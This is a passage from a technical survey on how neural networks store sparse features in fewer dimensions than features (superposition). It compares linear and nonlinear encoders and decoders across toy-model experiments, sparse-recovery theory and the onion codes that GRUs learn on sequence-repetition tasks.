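q is ½ at the number of each active feature. At any other whole number, the product is at least 1, so q is at most −½. A threshold at zero therefore identifies every active feature. Expanding q gives a polynomial of degree 2k whose leading coefficient is always −1. The encoder stores the other 2k coefficients as h. To read feature j, the decoder multiplies them by fixed powers of j, sums the results and adds the bias −j²ᵏ. If fewer than k features are active, the encoder can fill S with unused numbers above n.

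The width is 2k for any n, or 20 dimensions when ten of 10,000 features are active. A linear encoder with a threshold decoder needs at least 81. The encoder is nonlinear because the coefficients contain products of the index numbers of different active features. But the constant term can be nearly 10⁸⁰ and must be correct to within ½, which makes this code as impractical as the binary weights. The construction proves that a nonlinear encoder can compensate for a weak decoder, but it doesn't show how much it can do so at realistic precision.

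### One-bit encoders

Precision is lowest when each hidden dimension stores only a sign. Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, studied the encoder h = sign(Bx), where B is a matrix with m rows and every hidden number is 1 or −1. They chose the sign function because a network with a smooth nonlinearity can become nearly linear by shrinking its weights. Shrinking B doesn't change sign(Bx), so this encoder can't become linear that way.

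They first paired it with a linear decoder. Each feature was zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise normally distributed, scaled so that its variance was 1 for every p. Kögler and colleagues proved that, for large n and m, a form of gradient descent reaches an error per feature of

1 − (2/π)(m/n).

The sparsity p does not appear. Training follows the same path as on dense normal data and ends with perpendicular rows of B that point in essentially random directions. Each hidden unit adds up many features before taking the sign, and the sum looks the same whether a few features are strong or many are weak.

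A linear encoder with a linear decoder has an error of 1 − m/n, so the one-bit code explains 2/π, or about 64%, as much variance while storing only one bit per dimension. This is consistent with the earlier result that, when the decoder is linear, no nonlinear encoder can achieve a lower squared error than the best linear encoder.

For other distributions, Kögler and colleagues compared the random rotation with a code that gives m features a dimension each and stores their signs. The second code has lower error when a feature's average absolute value exceeds √(2/π), about 0.80. Sparse normal features never meet this condition. Features that are 0 or ±1/√p have an average absolute value of √p, so they meet it when p is above 2/π, about 0.64. In simulations with 200 features and 200 dimensions, gradient descent found the random rotation below this value of p and the one-feature-per-dimension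 code above it. Above the transition, the loss plateaued at the level for dense normal data before dropping, and this plateau lasted longer as p approached 0.64. The evidence for this transition comes from comparing two codes and from simulations, whereas the result for sparse normal features is a theorem about training.

So with a linear decoder, training makes no use of sparsity when features are sparse. Kögler and colleagues remedied this by applying one adjustable nonlinear function, a straight line plus an S-shaped curve, to each decoder output. For a random rotation, each linear reading is the feature's value times a constant, plus approximately normal noise. The best function outputs the average feature value given that reading, which pulls weak readings towards zero and leaves strong ones nearly unchanged. For sparse normal features, this function lowered the error at every p between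 0 and 1.

For features that are 0 or ±1/√p with p = 0.05 and m = n, the linear decoder has an error of 0.36. The best nonlinear function reduces this to below 0.02, according to the formula from Kögler and colleagues, but moves the transition between the two codes only slightly, from 0.64 to about 0.67.

Kögler and colleagues reduced the error further by adding decoding layers modelled on an algorithm that estimates x, passes the estimate through B again, compares the result with the observed signs and corrects the estimate. With three such layers, 500 features and p = 0.3, the error came close to the lowest possible for a randomly rotated encoder. A deep, fully connected decoder did no better than the single nonlinear function. They attributed this to the difficulty of training the deep decoder.

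### Storing values with their indices

The most direct nonlinear code for sparse inputs is a list of the k largest values and their indices, which takes 2k numbers. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues, 2011) proved that linear codes need on the order of k log(n/k) numbers for the same kind of guarantee. The guarantee is that for every input, including those that are only roughly sparse, the total absolute error is at most a constant times the total absolute value of everything outside the k largest features.

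The logarithm comes from inputs with a tail of weak features, so this does not contradict Wu and Verdú, whose sparse features are exactly zero when inactive. The proof shows why a linear encoder has trouble with such inputs. In the proof, Do Ba and colleagues build an input from about log n sparse layers, each several times as strong as the next.

1. A decoder that meets the guarantee can identify the strongest layer from h.
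2. Because the encoder is linear, subtracting that layer's code from h leaves exactly the code of the remaining layers.
3. Repeating this recovers every layer, so h must contain order k log(n/k) · log n bits.
4. Each hidden number holds only order log n bits, so there must be at least order k log(n/k) of them.

The list avoids this problem because it drops the weaker layers before compressing. A linear encoder cannot discard a feature only when it is weak. Nonlinear encoding may therefore help when inputs contain many weak features that the decoder does not need.

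A list of the active features is short but sensitive to small errors. An index between 1 and 10,000 takes about 13 bits, so with 8-bit hidden numbers each index fills two of them. With a third number for each feature's value, ten active features need 30 dimensions. An error of one part in 10,000 in an index replaces the feature with the one numbered next to it, which may be completely unrelated. In a linear code, an error of that size changes each reading by a similarly small amount. Vompa makes this comparison and adds that the jumps in an index-based code make gradient-based training intractable, though not impossible. Changing the input slightly usually leaves an index unchanged, so the gradient doesn't indicate which index would be better.

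*Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation* (2020) gives a more general limit on stable codes, whose encoders and decoders magnify differences by at most a fixed factor. It compares the worst-case error of a stable code with m hidden numbers to that of the best m-bit description of the same set of inputs. If the stable code's error falls as a power of m, the m-bit description's error must fall at least as fast. Each hidden number in a stable code is therefore worth little more than a fixed number of bits. Codes that are continuous but not stable are not subject to this limit, but they magnify small errors without bound.

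## Experiments with a linear encoder and a ReLU decoder

Most of the codes compared so far were designed by hand. Training a network shows which code gradient descent reaches. Elhage and colleagues ran the original experiments in 2022 on the standard toy model, x̂ = ReLU(W′Wx + b).

### Twenty features in five dimensions

Like the linear model described earlier, their basic networks have 20 features and five hidden dimensions, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before it. They trained one network at each of several sparsity levels and measured two things for every feature. The first is the length of the feature's direction, which is near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it drops it. The second is how much the feature shares dimensions with others. To measure this, they scaled its direction to length 1, took the inner product with every other feature's direction,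 and summed the squares. The sum is 0 if the feature has a dimension to itself. If the sum is 1 or more, some group of other features can produce as strong a reading for the feature as the feature itself does.

With dense features, the ReLU network kept the same five features as the linear one. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them. The extra features first appeared in antipodal pairs, and other arrangements replaced the pairs at higher sparsity. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones last. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

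### The phase diagram

Many features change at once in these networks, so Elhage and colleagues went back to two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the others. The resulting map has three regions: one where the network stores only the first feature, one where it stores the two features in opposite directions, and one where it stores only the second.

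We can work out roughly where the boundaries should be. As before, opposite directions without a bias cause an error only when both features are active, and the smaller of the two values sets its size. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average square of the smaller one is 1/6. If the less important feature has an importance of a, compared with 1 for the other, sharing has a weighted error of p²(1 + a)/6. Dropping the less important feature and guessing its mean costs a(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing is better if

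p < 2a/(1 + 2.5a).

For equally important features, p must be below about 0.57. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, p must be below 0.16.

This also explains the order in which features start sharing dimensions in the 20-feature networks, at least if they share only in pairs. The sixth feature is 0.7 times as important as the fifth, so pairing those two lowers the error once p is below about 0.51. Pairing the tenth feature with the first lowers the error only once p is below about 0.07.

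The trained map shows the abrupt changes that such a comparison predicts, but it is blurry where the three regions meet. McGrath solved the two-feature model exactly and found that the best weights change smoothly there instead of jumping, which explains the blur. McGrath also found settings where the loss has two minima. Near a boundary, far fewer starting points may lead to the better minimum than to the worse one, so a network trained there can easily learn the second-best code.

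Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced the map and found that it also looked quite different when the decoder used other activation functions. The figures of 0.57 and 0.16 therefore apply to ReLU decoders and evenly spread values, not to bottlenecks in general.

### Polygons and polytopes

With equally important features, the trained directions form regular shapes. Five features in two dimensions, each active with probability 0.05, form a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues then changed how often one of the five was active. The other four directions moved away from that feature's direction when it was active more often and toward it when it was active less often. Below a certain frequency, the network switched to storing the four common features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the rare one. Each feature's capacity, the fraction of a dimension it occupies, changed from 2/5 for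 all five features to 1/2 for the four common ones and 0 for the rare one, so the total stayed at two dimensions.

"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports a larger version with 400 features in 30 dimensions, trained at different levels of sparsity. Dividing 30 by the sum of the feature vectors' squared lengths gives the number of dimensions per stored feature, since stored features have lengths near 1. As the features became sparser, this ratio stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range instead of falling smoothly, because the network had packed almost all the stored features into antipodal pairs. The capacities of individual features clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (eight points in three dimensions, like a cube with one face twisted).

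All of these shapes fit in three dimensions or fewer, although the layer has 30. The network split its features into small groups, each in a subspace perpendicular to the others, so a feature interferes only with members of its own group. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and a separate antipodal pair. Each feature in the triangle gets 2/3 of a dimension and each in the pair gets 1/2, rather than all five getting 3/5. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities can add up to m only if the features split in this way. Splitting also makes it less likely that several interfering features are active together.

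The shapes resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. The analogy holds best when p is small, because each pair of stored features then contributes a penalty that depends on the angle between them.

Networks with two hidden dimensions were hard to train, even harder than networks with three, so Elhage and colleagues fitted each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. The clean polygons come from these best runs. Two of them later added that the structure is cleaner when more features compete for the space and when training lasts longer. In the original paper, Elhage and colleagues called the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and thought some of it was probably peculiar to the toy model. The basic results are better supported, since researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and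 OpenAI, among others, reproduced them independently.

### Large networks with interchangeable features

Small networks settle into recognisable shapes because a few vectors determine the whole solution. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) instead studied large n, with all features equally important and equally sparse. They also untied the weights, so the decoder has its own matrix D and the output is ReLU(DWx + b). They trained networks with up to 8,192 features.

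As before, let M = DW. In one of Cowsik and colleagues' networks, with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries of M were all about 1.29 and the biases all about −0.18, each varying by around 0.01. The off-diagonal entries looked like random noise around zero. In larger networks, the diagonal entry, bias and total squared leakage varied even less from row to row. Cowsik and colleagues call this a statistical permutation symmetry. Exchanging two features would change the individual entries of M but not these summary numbers.

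The symmetry makes the loss simple enough to calculate. Feature i's output is

ReLU( a(xᵢ + νᵢ) + b ),

where a is the common diagonal entry and νᵢ is the interference, relative to the signal. Interference is a sum of many small terms, so it has nearly a normal distribution, and the bias can absorb its mean. Only a, b and the standard deviation σ of the interference are left. Training can set a and b freely, but the trace argument used earlier for untied weights limits σ:

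σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1).

The first factor is the variance of one feature. Equality requires M to be a multiple of an orthogonal projection. Tied weights can produce such a matrix, so untying them doesn't help here.

Suppose the layer has a tenth as many dimensions as there are features. If each feature is active with probability p = 0.05, the standard deviation of the interference, σ, is at least 0.38, which is large for features whose active values lie between 0 and 1. With p = 0.005, σ can be as low as 0.12, and a small negative bias removes most of the interference from the outputs of inactive features.

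To check that nothing else about the weights matters, Cowsik and colleagues built a code by hand. They started from a Hadamard matrix, an n × n array of 1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, and picked m of its columns. Feature i's direction is the m entries of row i in those columns, divided by √m. This code reaches the minimum σ, and with a and b set numerically, its loss essentially matched that of trained networks. A plot of its M shows a fractal pattern like a Persian rug, while a trained M looks like noise. The pattern doesn't affect the loss, so there is no point in interpreting it entry by entry.

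The predicted loss has two regimes when p is small. If m/n is much smaller than p, interference overwhelms the signal and the error per feature stays near p/3, the same as for a network that stores nothing. If m/n is much larger than p, the error per feature is between order p²n/m and order (p²n/m) log(1/p). Since a linear autoencoder cannot exploit sparsity, the ReLU network does far better for small p, even at values of m well below n.

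The lower of these two limits applies to any decoder that computes each feature's value from that feature's own linear reading, even one that is also given the list of active features. For an active feature, the decoder receives only xᵢ + νᵢ and can't separate the value from the interference. This leaves an error of order σ² whenever the feature is active, or about p²n/m on average. Replacing ReLU with a better function of the same reading can therefore improve the loss by at most a constant factor, apart from the logarithm. This argument requires active features to take a range of values. If they always had the value 1, a decoder given that list would make no error.

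### When a narrow layer drops features

The symmetric solution treats every feature the same way. Guo and colleagues found that training does not always produce this solution, even when the features are identical. They used tied weights and the setting from their earlier calculation, with 10,000 features, p = 0.005 and strengths between 0 and 2. They started each network from random unit vectors and trained it for 30,000 steps on freshly generated inputs.

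In narrow layers, the features split into a stored group, whose directions kept lengths of order 1, and a second group, whose directions shrank almost to zero. Lengths and biases were nearly equal within each group. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. As the layer widened, more features joined the stored group, and from a width of about 350 every feature was stored. Guo and colleagues call this a transition from partial to full representation. Superposition occurs both before and after the transition, because even the narrow layers stored more features than they had dimensions.

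The split follows from comparing what a feature costs when stored and when dropped. A dropped feature costs its variance, about 4p/3 for these strengths, whatever the width. A stored feature suffers interference from all the other stored features. If there are r of those, Guo and colleagues approximate its error, for small p and large m, as

(2/3) p² (r/m) ln(1/p).

Adding one more feature to the stored group costs twice this amount, since the newcomer has an error of its own and also raises everyone else's. Storing more features lowers the total loss until that doubled cost reaches 4p/3, which happens at

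r = m / (p ln(1/p)).

For p = 0.005, this is about 38 features per dimension. All n features are stored once m reaches np ln(1/p), or about 265 in this experiment. The trained networks needed somewhat more, which isn't surprising because the formula assumes ln(1/p) is much larger than 1, and here it is 5.3. A more detailed numerical version of the theory matched the trained networks closely. In general, the critical width is of order np log(1/p), where np is the mean number of active features.

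Putting these approximations together gives a rough idea of what the ReLU is worth. The linear figures are exact.

| Width m | Features stored (ReLU) | Error per feature (ReLU) | Error per feature (best linear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3,800 | 0.0054 | 0.0066 |
| 265 | 10,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0065 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0060 |

A network that stores nothing has an error of 0.0066. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features. In this range, the loss grows in proportion to the number of active features and falls only slowly as m increases. Well above the critical width, all of the loss comes from interference. The loss then falls as 1/m, as researchers have also reported for language models, and roughly quadruples when the number of active features doubles.

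The logarithm comes from the error that filtering out interference leaves in the readings of active features. Almost all features are inactive on any input, so even a little leakage into each would add up. The best bias is therefore large enough to keep an inactive feature's output at zero unless its interference exceeds √(2 ln(1/p)) standard deviations, or about 3.3 here. But that bias also lowers the readings of active features. Slightly longer directions could correct this exactly if every active feature had the same strength, but strengths vary, so some error remains.

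Training also produced an improvement that the simple theory does not predict. In a variant where all directions had to have the same length, the average squared overlap fell to the Welch minimum, so the variance of the interference could not fall any further. Instead, the shape of the distribution changed. Large positive values, which get through the ReLU, became rarer than in a normal distribution, and large negative values, which don't matter for inactive features, became more common. The effect shrinks as m/n falls, so in very narrow layers trained directions behave much like random ones.

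These networks are not perfectly optimised. The best output for a dropped feature is its mean, but training usually made its bias negative, so the output was zero. Once a ReLU's input is negative on every example, its gradient is zero and the bias stops changing. For features this rare, the extra loss is negligible.

### Unequal frequencies

Real features differ widely in how often they occur. Guo and colleagues made the probability that feature i is active proportional to i^(−γ), keeping the mean number of active features fixed. At γ = 0 all features are equally common, and a larger γ makes their frequencies more unequal. When frequencies are unequal, a network in partial representation mostly stores the common features and drops the rare ones. Greater inequality raises the critical width, because the network represents the rarest features last, but it lowers the loss.

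The loss falls because the network divides its space unevenly. Common features get a larger fraction of a dimension and receive less interference, so they need less filtering. Their biases are therefore closer to zero and their direction vectors slightly shorter. Guo and colleagues derived these changes for features with slightly unequal frequencies. The derivation correctly predicted whether each quantity would increase or decrease in the trained networks, but not by how much. With γ = 0.2, the most common feature is already active about five times as often as the average one, well outside the range where the derivation is accurate.

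Features separate clearly into stored and dropped groups only up to a γ of about 1. At γ = 2, in networks with one active feature on average, the lengths varied continuously from the most common feature to the rarest, with no gap between the groups. The sharp transition therefore depends on feature frequencies being fairly uniform. A real dataset whose frequencies fall off steeply should produce many half-stored features instead.

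### Correlated features

Besides independent features, Elhage and colleagues tested pairs that always switch on together, though with unrelated strengths. With three such pairs in two dimensions and very sparse data, the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the two directions in each pair moved together until they merged, and the network stored only their sum. At high density the solution was the same as PCA. When there were enough dimensions, correlated features got perpendicular directions. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite directions.

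Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies that networks can mix. Prieto and colleagues extended this work to correlations from real text. They divided WikiText-103, an encyclopedia corpus, into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. For each block, they recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred, leaving out words such as "the", so each word is a feature with value 0 or 1. They then trained the standard toy model, with and without the ReLU, on about 1.6 million of these records.

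When features are correlated, interference can help reconstruct them. Suppose the data, after subtracting the mean, lie in an m-dimensional subspace, and let M be the projection onto it. Then M reproduces every centered input x exactly, even though each diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ may be well below 1. Feature i contributes only Mᵢᵢxᵢ to its own reconstruction, and the other features supply the remaining (1 − Mᵢᵢ)xᵢ through terms that would normally count as interference. Real text data lie only approximately in such a subspace, so some error remains.

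This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the directions in a projection add up to m, while a code that relies on filtering needs a length of about 1 for every feature it stores. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the projection, especially when m is small. Consistent with this, words with related meanings formed clusters in trained networks with 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

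A smaller experiment, with 12 synthetic features arranged in a cycle like the months, shows the switch between the two strategies more clearly. Neighbouring features tend to occur together. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circular arrangement as the linear one. From six to ten dimensions it stored the features as antipodal pairs, and at 12 each feature had its own dimension. Correlation is probably not the only reason for the circle, because dense features also favour PCA. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, each feature is active on roughly 36% of inputs.

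### Does sharing need a nonlinear decoder?

In the text data, the 12 months form a circle, and no two of their directions are perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues trained a purely linear decoder to read the months from a network with 1,000 dimensions. It reached an R² of 0.98, so the months are in linear superposition by the researchers' definition. The researchers then tested all the words in a network with 800 dimensions, using a lenient threshold of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words passed with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

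These numbers are weaker evidence against the need for a ReLU than they may seem. Only 522 words are linearly readable and the layer has 800 dimensions, so it could have given each of those words its own dimension. Even without correlations, 800 dimensions could hold up to 1,600 features at an R² of 0.5. The months have the same problem, because a linear decoder can perfectly separate any 12 linearly independent directions if nothing else interferes, and 1,000 dimensions leave plenty of room for that. The definition of linear superposition requires overlap and linear readability, but not more features than dimensions. Among the words the network recovered to this standard, those that needed a nonlinear decoder outnumbered the others by almost eight to one.

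Individual words are better evidence that interference can help. The network's estimate of "Beatles" has an R² near zero when that is the only active word but above 0.5 on real validation text, so the difference must come from the other words. Interference improved the estimate in 81% of the samples that contained "Beatles", and the surnames of the band's members behaved similarly. "Christmas" is common enough to get a longer direction, but on its own it produces a reading of only 0.2 instead of 1, and words like "December" supply much of the rest.

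The ReLU is still essential in these cases. Text about the Beatles doesn't always contain the word "Beatles", but the context raises the reading for that word whether or not it is present. A negative bias followed by the ReLU keeps the output at zero when the word is absent. As a result, the network reconstructs words poorly in unusual contexts. It can barely reconstruct "mbar", a unit of air pressure, unless other weather terms are nearby, because it has in effect learned to predict the word from its context.

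Prieto and colleagues plotted only the words that were reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, and found that they still formed sensible clusters. The network with 200 dimensions grouped words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology separately, although it only partly reconstructed many of them. Finding that a word's direction is close to those of related words therefore doesn't show that the layer stores the word itself.

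Correlations thus give a network a second way to share dimensions, which a linear decoder can partly use. How much each mechanism contributes depends on the data and the width, and Prieto and colleagues have no general formula for it. They used tied weights throughout, so it is also unknown how much a decoder with separate weights would change the relative contributions.

### Changing what the network is trained to do

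All of these networks minimise squared error over every feature, active or not. Almost all features are inactive on a sparse input, so most of the outputs should be zero. The ReLU helps so much largely because it makes those zeros easy to produce.

In an informal experiment from 2025, two researchers removed the ReLU and trained a linear network with 100 features and two hidden dimensions. Each input had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and more than 99% of inputs also had at least one other feature at a strength of up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target. The network spread the feature directions around the plane, and for 31 of the 100 features, activating the feature alone made its own output the largest. When the training inputs contained only the target feature, that number could rise above 50. The researchers spent about 30 hours on the experiment and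 say they are not confident in the findings.

The result is easy to believe, but it has little bearing on how features are stored under the usual loss. If only the target is ever active, a single hidden dimension is enough for any number of features. When every feature has a weight of 1, each output equals the target's value, so the loss is exactly zero, but the hidden number contains no information about which feature is active. Picking out the largest of 100 outputs is a nonlinear step, and the two researchers acknowledge that their loss may hide a selection of this kind. In two dimensions, if the features have directions of equal length at different angles, a feature active alone always has the largest reading, however many features there are. But its neighbours on the circle have readings almost as high, which squared error over all features would penalize heavily.

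So whether sharing needs a nonlinearity depends on the loss. In a layer where features share dimensions, a linear readout can recover the strength of a feature already known to be present, but it usually can't also identify which features are absent.

How heavily the loss penalizes large errors can matter as well. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* describes a dispute about a related task, in which a network with 50 hidden neurons must apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Bhagat and colleagues argued that networks trained on squared error mostly exploit a term in the task that mixes the inputs, and don't really compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained with the fourth power of the error and obtained a network that did compute in superposition, with each feature spread over its own small set of neurons. One error of 1 counts as much as 100 errors of 0.1 under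 squared error, but as much as 10,000 under the fourth power. The fourth power therefore penalizes dropping a feature completely much more than reading many features slightly wrong.

Other changes to the objective reduce sharing. Elhage and colleagues removed it from their toy models by penalising the sum of the absolute values of the hidden numbers, but this increased the reconstruction loss. They also tested inputs with perturbations designed to do as much damage as possible, limited to a tenth of the average input's length. Networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these perturbations when features began to share dimensions, and the vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. An attacker can change many inactive features slightly at once so that all their interference affects the same output, which almost never happens by chance. Training against such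 attacks reduced sharing, but eliminating it required perturbations with 80% of the input's length.

### A known list of features and a linear encoder

The experimenters chose the features in all of these networks, and that choice affects what counts as sharing. In the experiment with three correlated pairs, a network trained on dense data stores the sum of each pair. Someone who knows about the six features would say that each direction merges two of them, but someone who has only the hidden vectors would find three directions and might reasonably call each one a feature. The same ambiguity arises with text, where a direction shared by many weather terms could be a poor code for "mbar" or a good code for "this passage is about the weather". A toy model avoids this ambiguity because its loss is defined on the six features or the 10,000 words.

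The encoder is also restricted. Each network computes h = Wx, so gradient descent could only choose among sets of fixed directions. The encoder could not discard a weak feature only when stronger ones were present, or move h to a point that the ReLU decoder would read more accurately, as a nonlinear encoder can do for mixtures of two colours. Cowsik and colleagues conclude that ReLU is close to the best possible function of each reading, but they compare decoders only for vectors produced by a linear encoder. The trained networks show that features readily share dimensions under these conditions. Testing whether a network would still use fixed directions if it could learn something else requires a nonlinear encoder.

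## Experiments with networks that are free to encode nonlinearly

To test whether nonlinear encoding helps, we could train two autoencoders on the same sparse features, with the same hidden width, decoder and loss. One would have the linear encoder h = Wx and the other an encoder with several nonlinear layers, so any difference in error would come from the encoder. No such experiment seems to have been published. Toy models usually have a linear encoder, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner still used one in 2026. The experiments that allow a nonlinear encoder also change something else between runs, so for each one we have to ask whether the encoder, the decoder, the task or the loss produced the result.

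### The closest comparisons

Mousavi, Patel and Baraniuk (2015), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Structured Signal Recovery*, compressed images in two ways. In the first, a fixed random matrix took linear measurements, and a three-layer network reconstructed the image from them. In the second, the network had an extra layer at the front and learned its own measurements, F(Wx + b), where F is a nonlinear function. They report that this improved recovery. But the learned measurements were both nonlinear and adapted to the images, and adapted measurements can beat random ones even when they are linear, as PCA does when a few directions carry most of the variance. Isolating the effect of the nonlinearity would require a comparison with a network that learns linear measurements, where F is the identity. *DeepCodec* (2017), which uses convolutional networks, also compares learned nonlinear measurements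 with random ones.

The one-bit encoder of Kögler and colleagues, h = sign(Bx), can be compared with the linear encoder h = Bx. Suppose the rows of B come from a random rotation, and let r = m/n. In large networks, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in a linear reading of one feature is r/(1 − r) for the linear encoder and (2r/π)/(1 − 2r/π) for the sign encoder. The second formula is the first with 2r/π in place of r, so a sign encoder with 1,000 dimensions gives readings only as good as those of a linear encoder with about 637. This equivalence holds at any sparsity and for any function that the decoder applies to each reading separately.

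Kögler and colleagues also trained the one-bit encoder with a linear decoder on photographs of dogs, after making the pixels uncorrelated and setting 70% of them to zero. The final error matched their formula for dense, normally distributed data, so the network gained nothing from the zeros. These results are evidence against the sign function, which discards most of the precision in h. An encoder that keeps graded values might do better.

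Vompa comes closest to changing the encoder alone. It used a code with 1,024 features and 128 dimensions, and chose the coefficients of the active features by gradient descent to widen the gap between active and inactive readings. With these coefficients, a linear readout identified the active features better than it did from the ordinary sum. The principle is the same as in the earlier example, where moving the code for a mixture of red and green let the plain ReLU decoder read both colours correctly. The result shows that a better encoder can improve the readings when the decoder is weak. But Vompa optimised the coefficients directly instead of training a network to produce them, so it remains open whether training would find such an encoder.

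### A code that marks position by size

The best-studied case of a trained network with an unusual code comes from Csordás and colleagues. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a hidden vector from step to step. At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector u from the new symbol and the old hidden vector, and then mixes it in:

new h = (1 − z)·h + z·u.

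The gate z has one entry between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, and the network recomputes it at every step. This design does not force h to be a sum of fixed directions.

The networks had to read up to nine symbols, each drawn at random from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. Once a network has read the last symbol, h must contain all the information required to repeat the sequence. The natural features have the form "symbol a is at position j", which gives 9 × 30 = 270 features, with at most nine active at once. The networks with 48 to 256 hidden dimensions therefore had fewer dimensions than features, while those with 512 and 1,024 had more.

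Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position would have its own subspace. To test this, they froze a trained network, learned a rotation of its hidden space and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for about half the positions from one sequence's hidden vector into another's. If the guess was right, the network should then output a sequence with exactly those symbols exchanged. A second test looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both tests failed on the smallest networks, although those networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

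Csordás and colleagues found a third possibility by examining the gates. In a network with 1,024 dimensions, the gates for different coordinates closed at different positions in the sequence, and each coordinate then kept its value. In a network with 64 dimensions, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before. They call the smaller network's encoding an onion representation, because each position in the sequence corresponds to a different layer of magnitude.

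To test for such a code, they learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position and coordinate. The scale at position j was gγʲ + βj + b, whose main term shrinks exponentially with j. To replace one symbol with another, they subtracted the old symbol's vector from the new one's, multiplied the difference by the scale for that position, and added the result to h. The table gives average accuracies over five runs. The last column is for a linear probe used to predict the whole sequence from h at once.

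| Hidden dimensions | Repeats sequence | Edit by position subspace | Edit by pair subspace | Onion edit | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

Separate subspaces for single positions appear only when there are more dimensions than features. The onion edit works at every width, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network relies on an onion code. Csordás and colleagues think it works on wide networks because a different scale in each coordinate can imitate gates that close at different times. The evidence for the onion code in the two smallest networks is that the onion edit succeeds and the alternatives fail. The exponential decay also matters, since the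 onion edit succeeded only 21% of the time with γ and β fixed at 1.

### How a network reads an onion

Csordás and colleagues built a small model that shows the mechanism. The first symbol's vector enters h at full size, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16 and so on. The later symbols' scales add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67, so the first symbol always dominates. A linear layer that picks the symbol with the highest score can therefore identify it. The model then receives its own output as the next input and subtracts that symbol's vector from h, which leaves the second symbol dominant. All five trained copies of this model repeated the validation sequences perfectly.

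The method needs high precision. At a ratio of 0.4, the ninth symbol enters at a scale of 0.00066, which is too small to change a coordinate close to 1 in the 16-bit number format bf16. The GRUs nevertheless learned onion codes easily in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this may be because many coordinates store the same information.

Peeling off one layer at a time depends on feedback from the output. Csordás and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the same GRUs without feedback, so that the network received only blank symbols during repetition. With 64 dimensions, these networks still solved the task, but with a very different code. A linear probe recovered 89% of sequences from h, compared with 1% when there was feedback, and edits to pair subspaces worked 95% of the time. The width, the data and the form of the encoder were the same in both cases, so the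 code changed because of how the decoder could read it.

With 48 dimensions, the network without feedback did not solve the task well. A newly trained decoder that also lacked feedback recovered 77% of sequences from that network's hidden vectors, while one with feedback recovered 92% from the same vectors. So at the narrowest width, sequential decoding helped even with hidden vectors from a network that had never used it.

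### Is the onion code a nonlinear encoding?

Csordás and colleagues describe onion codes as nonlinear because no separate subspace holds the symbol at a given position, and present them as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks store everything they represent as directions. But an ideal onion code is linear under the definition of a linear encoder used for the toy model. If each feature is "symbol a is at position j", an active feature adds one fixed vector to h, which is symbol a's vector at the scale for position j. For a given symbol, the vectors for the nine positions may all point the same way and differ only in length.

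The onion edit supports this reading. The vector it adds depends on the old symbol, the new symbol and the position, but not on the other symbols in the sequence. If the encoder combined symbols in a strongly nonlinear way, adding the same vector would fail in most sequences. With 64 dimensions, the edit worked in 87% of cases. The other 13% may be due to nonlinearity in the encoder or to a poor fit.

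The code therefore resembles the one produced by a linear encoder with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, which stores many 0/1 features in one dimension. Both codes need a nonlinear decoder, and the GRU's decoder is strongly nonlinear because it picks the highest-scoring symbol and subtracts it, nine times. A non-recurrent neural network probe recovered only 4% of sequences from the 64-dimensional onion codes, but a probe designed to peel off symbols recovered 97%. In the terms of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, the features are represented approximately linearly but are not linearly accessible.

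This makes the experiment strong evidence that narrow networks can learn codes that linear probes miss, but weak evidence that compression favours a nonlinear encoder. An onion also gives access to symbols only in order or in reverse order, so it can't serve as a general memory. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs, though they suspect that transformers could learn similar codes because language models may have far more features than dimensions.

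### Layers that compute

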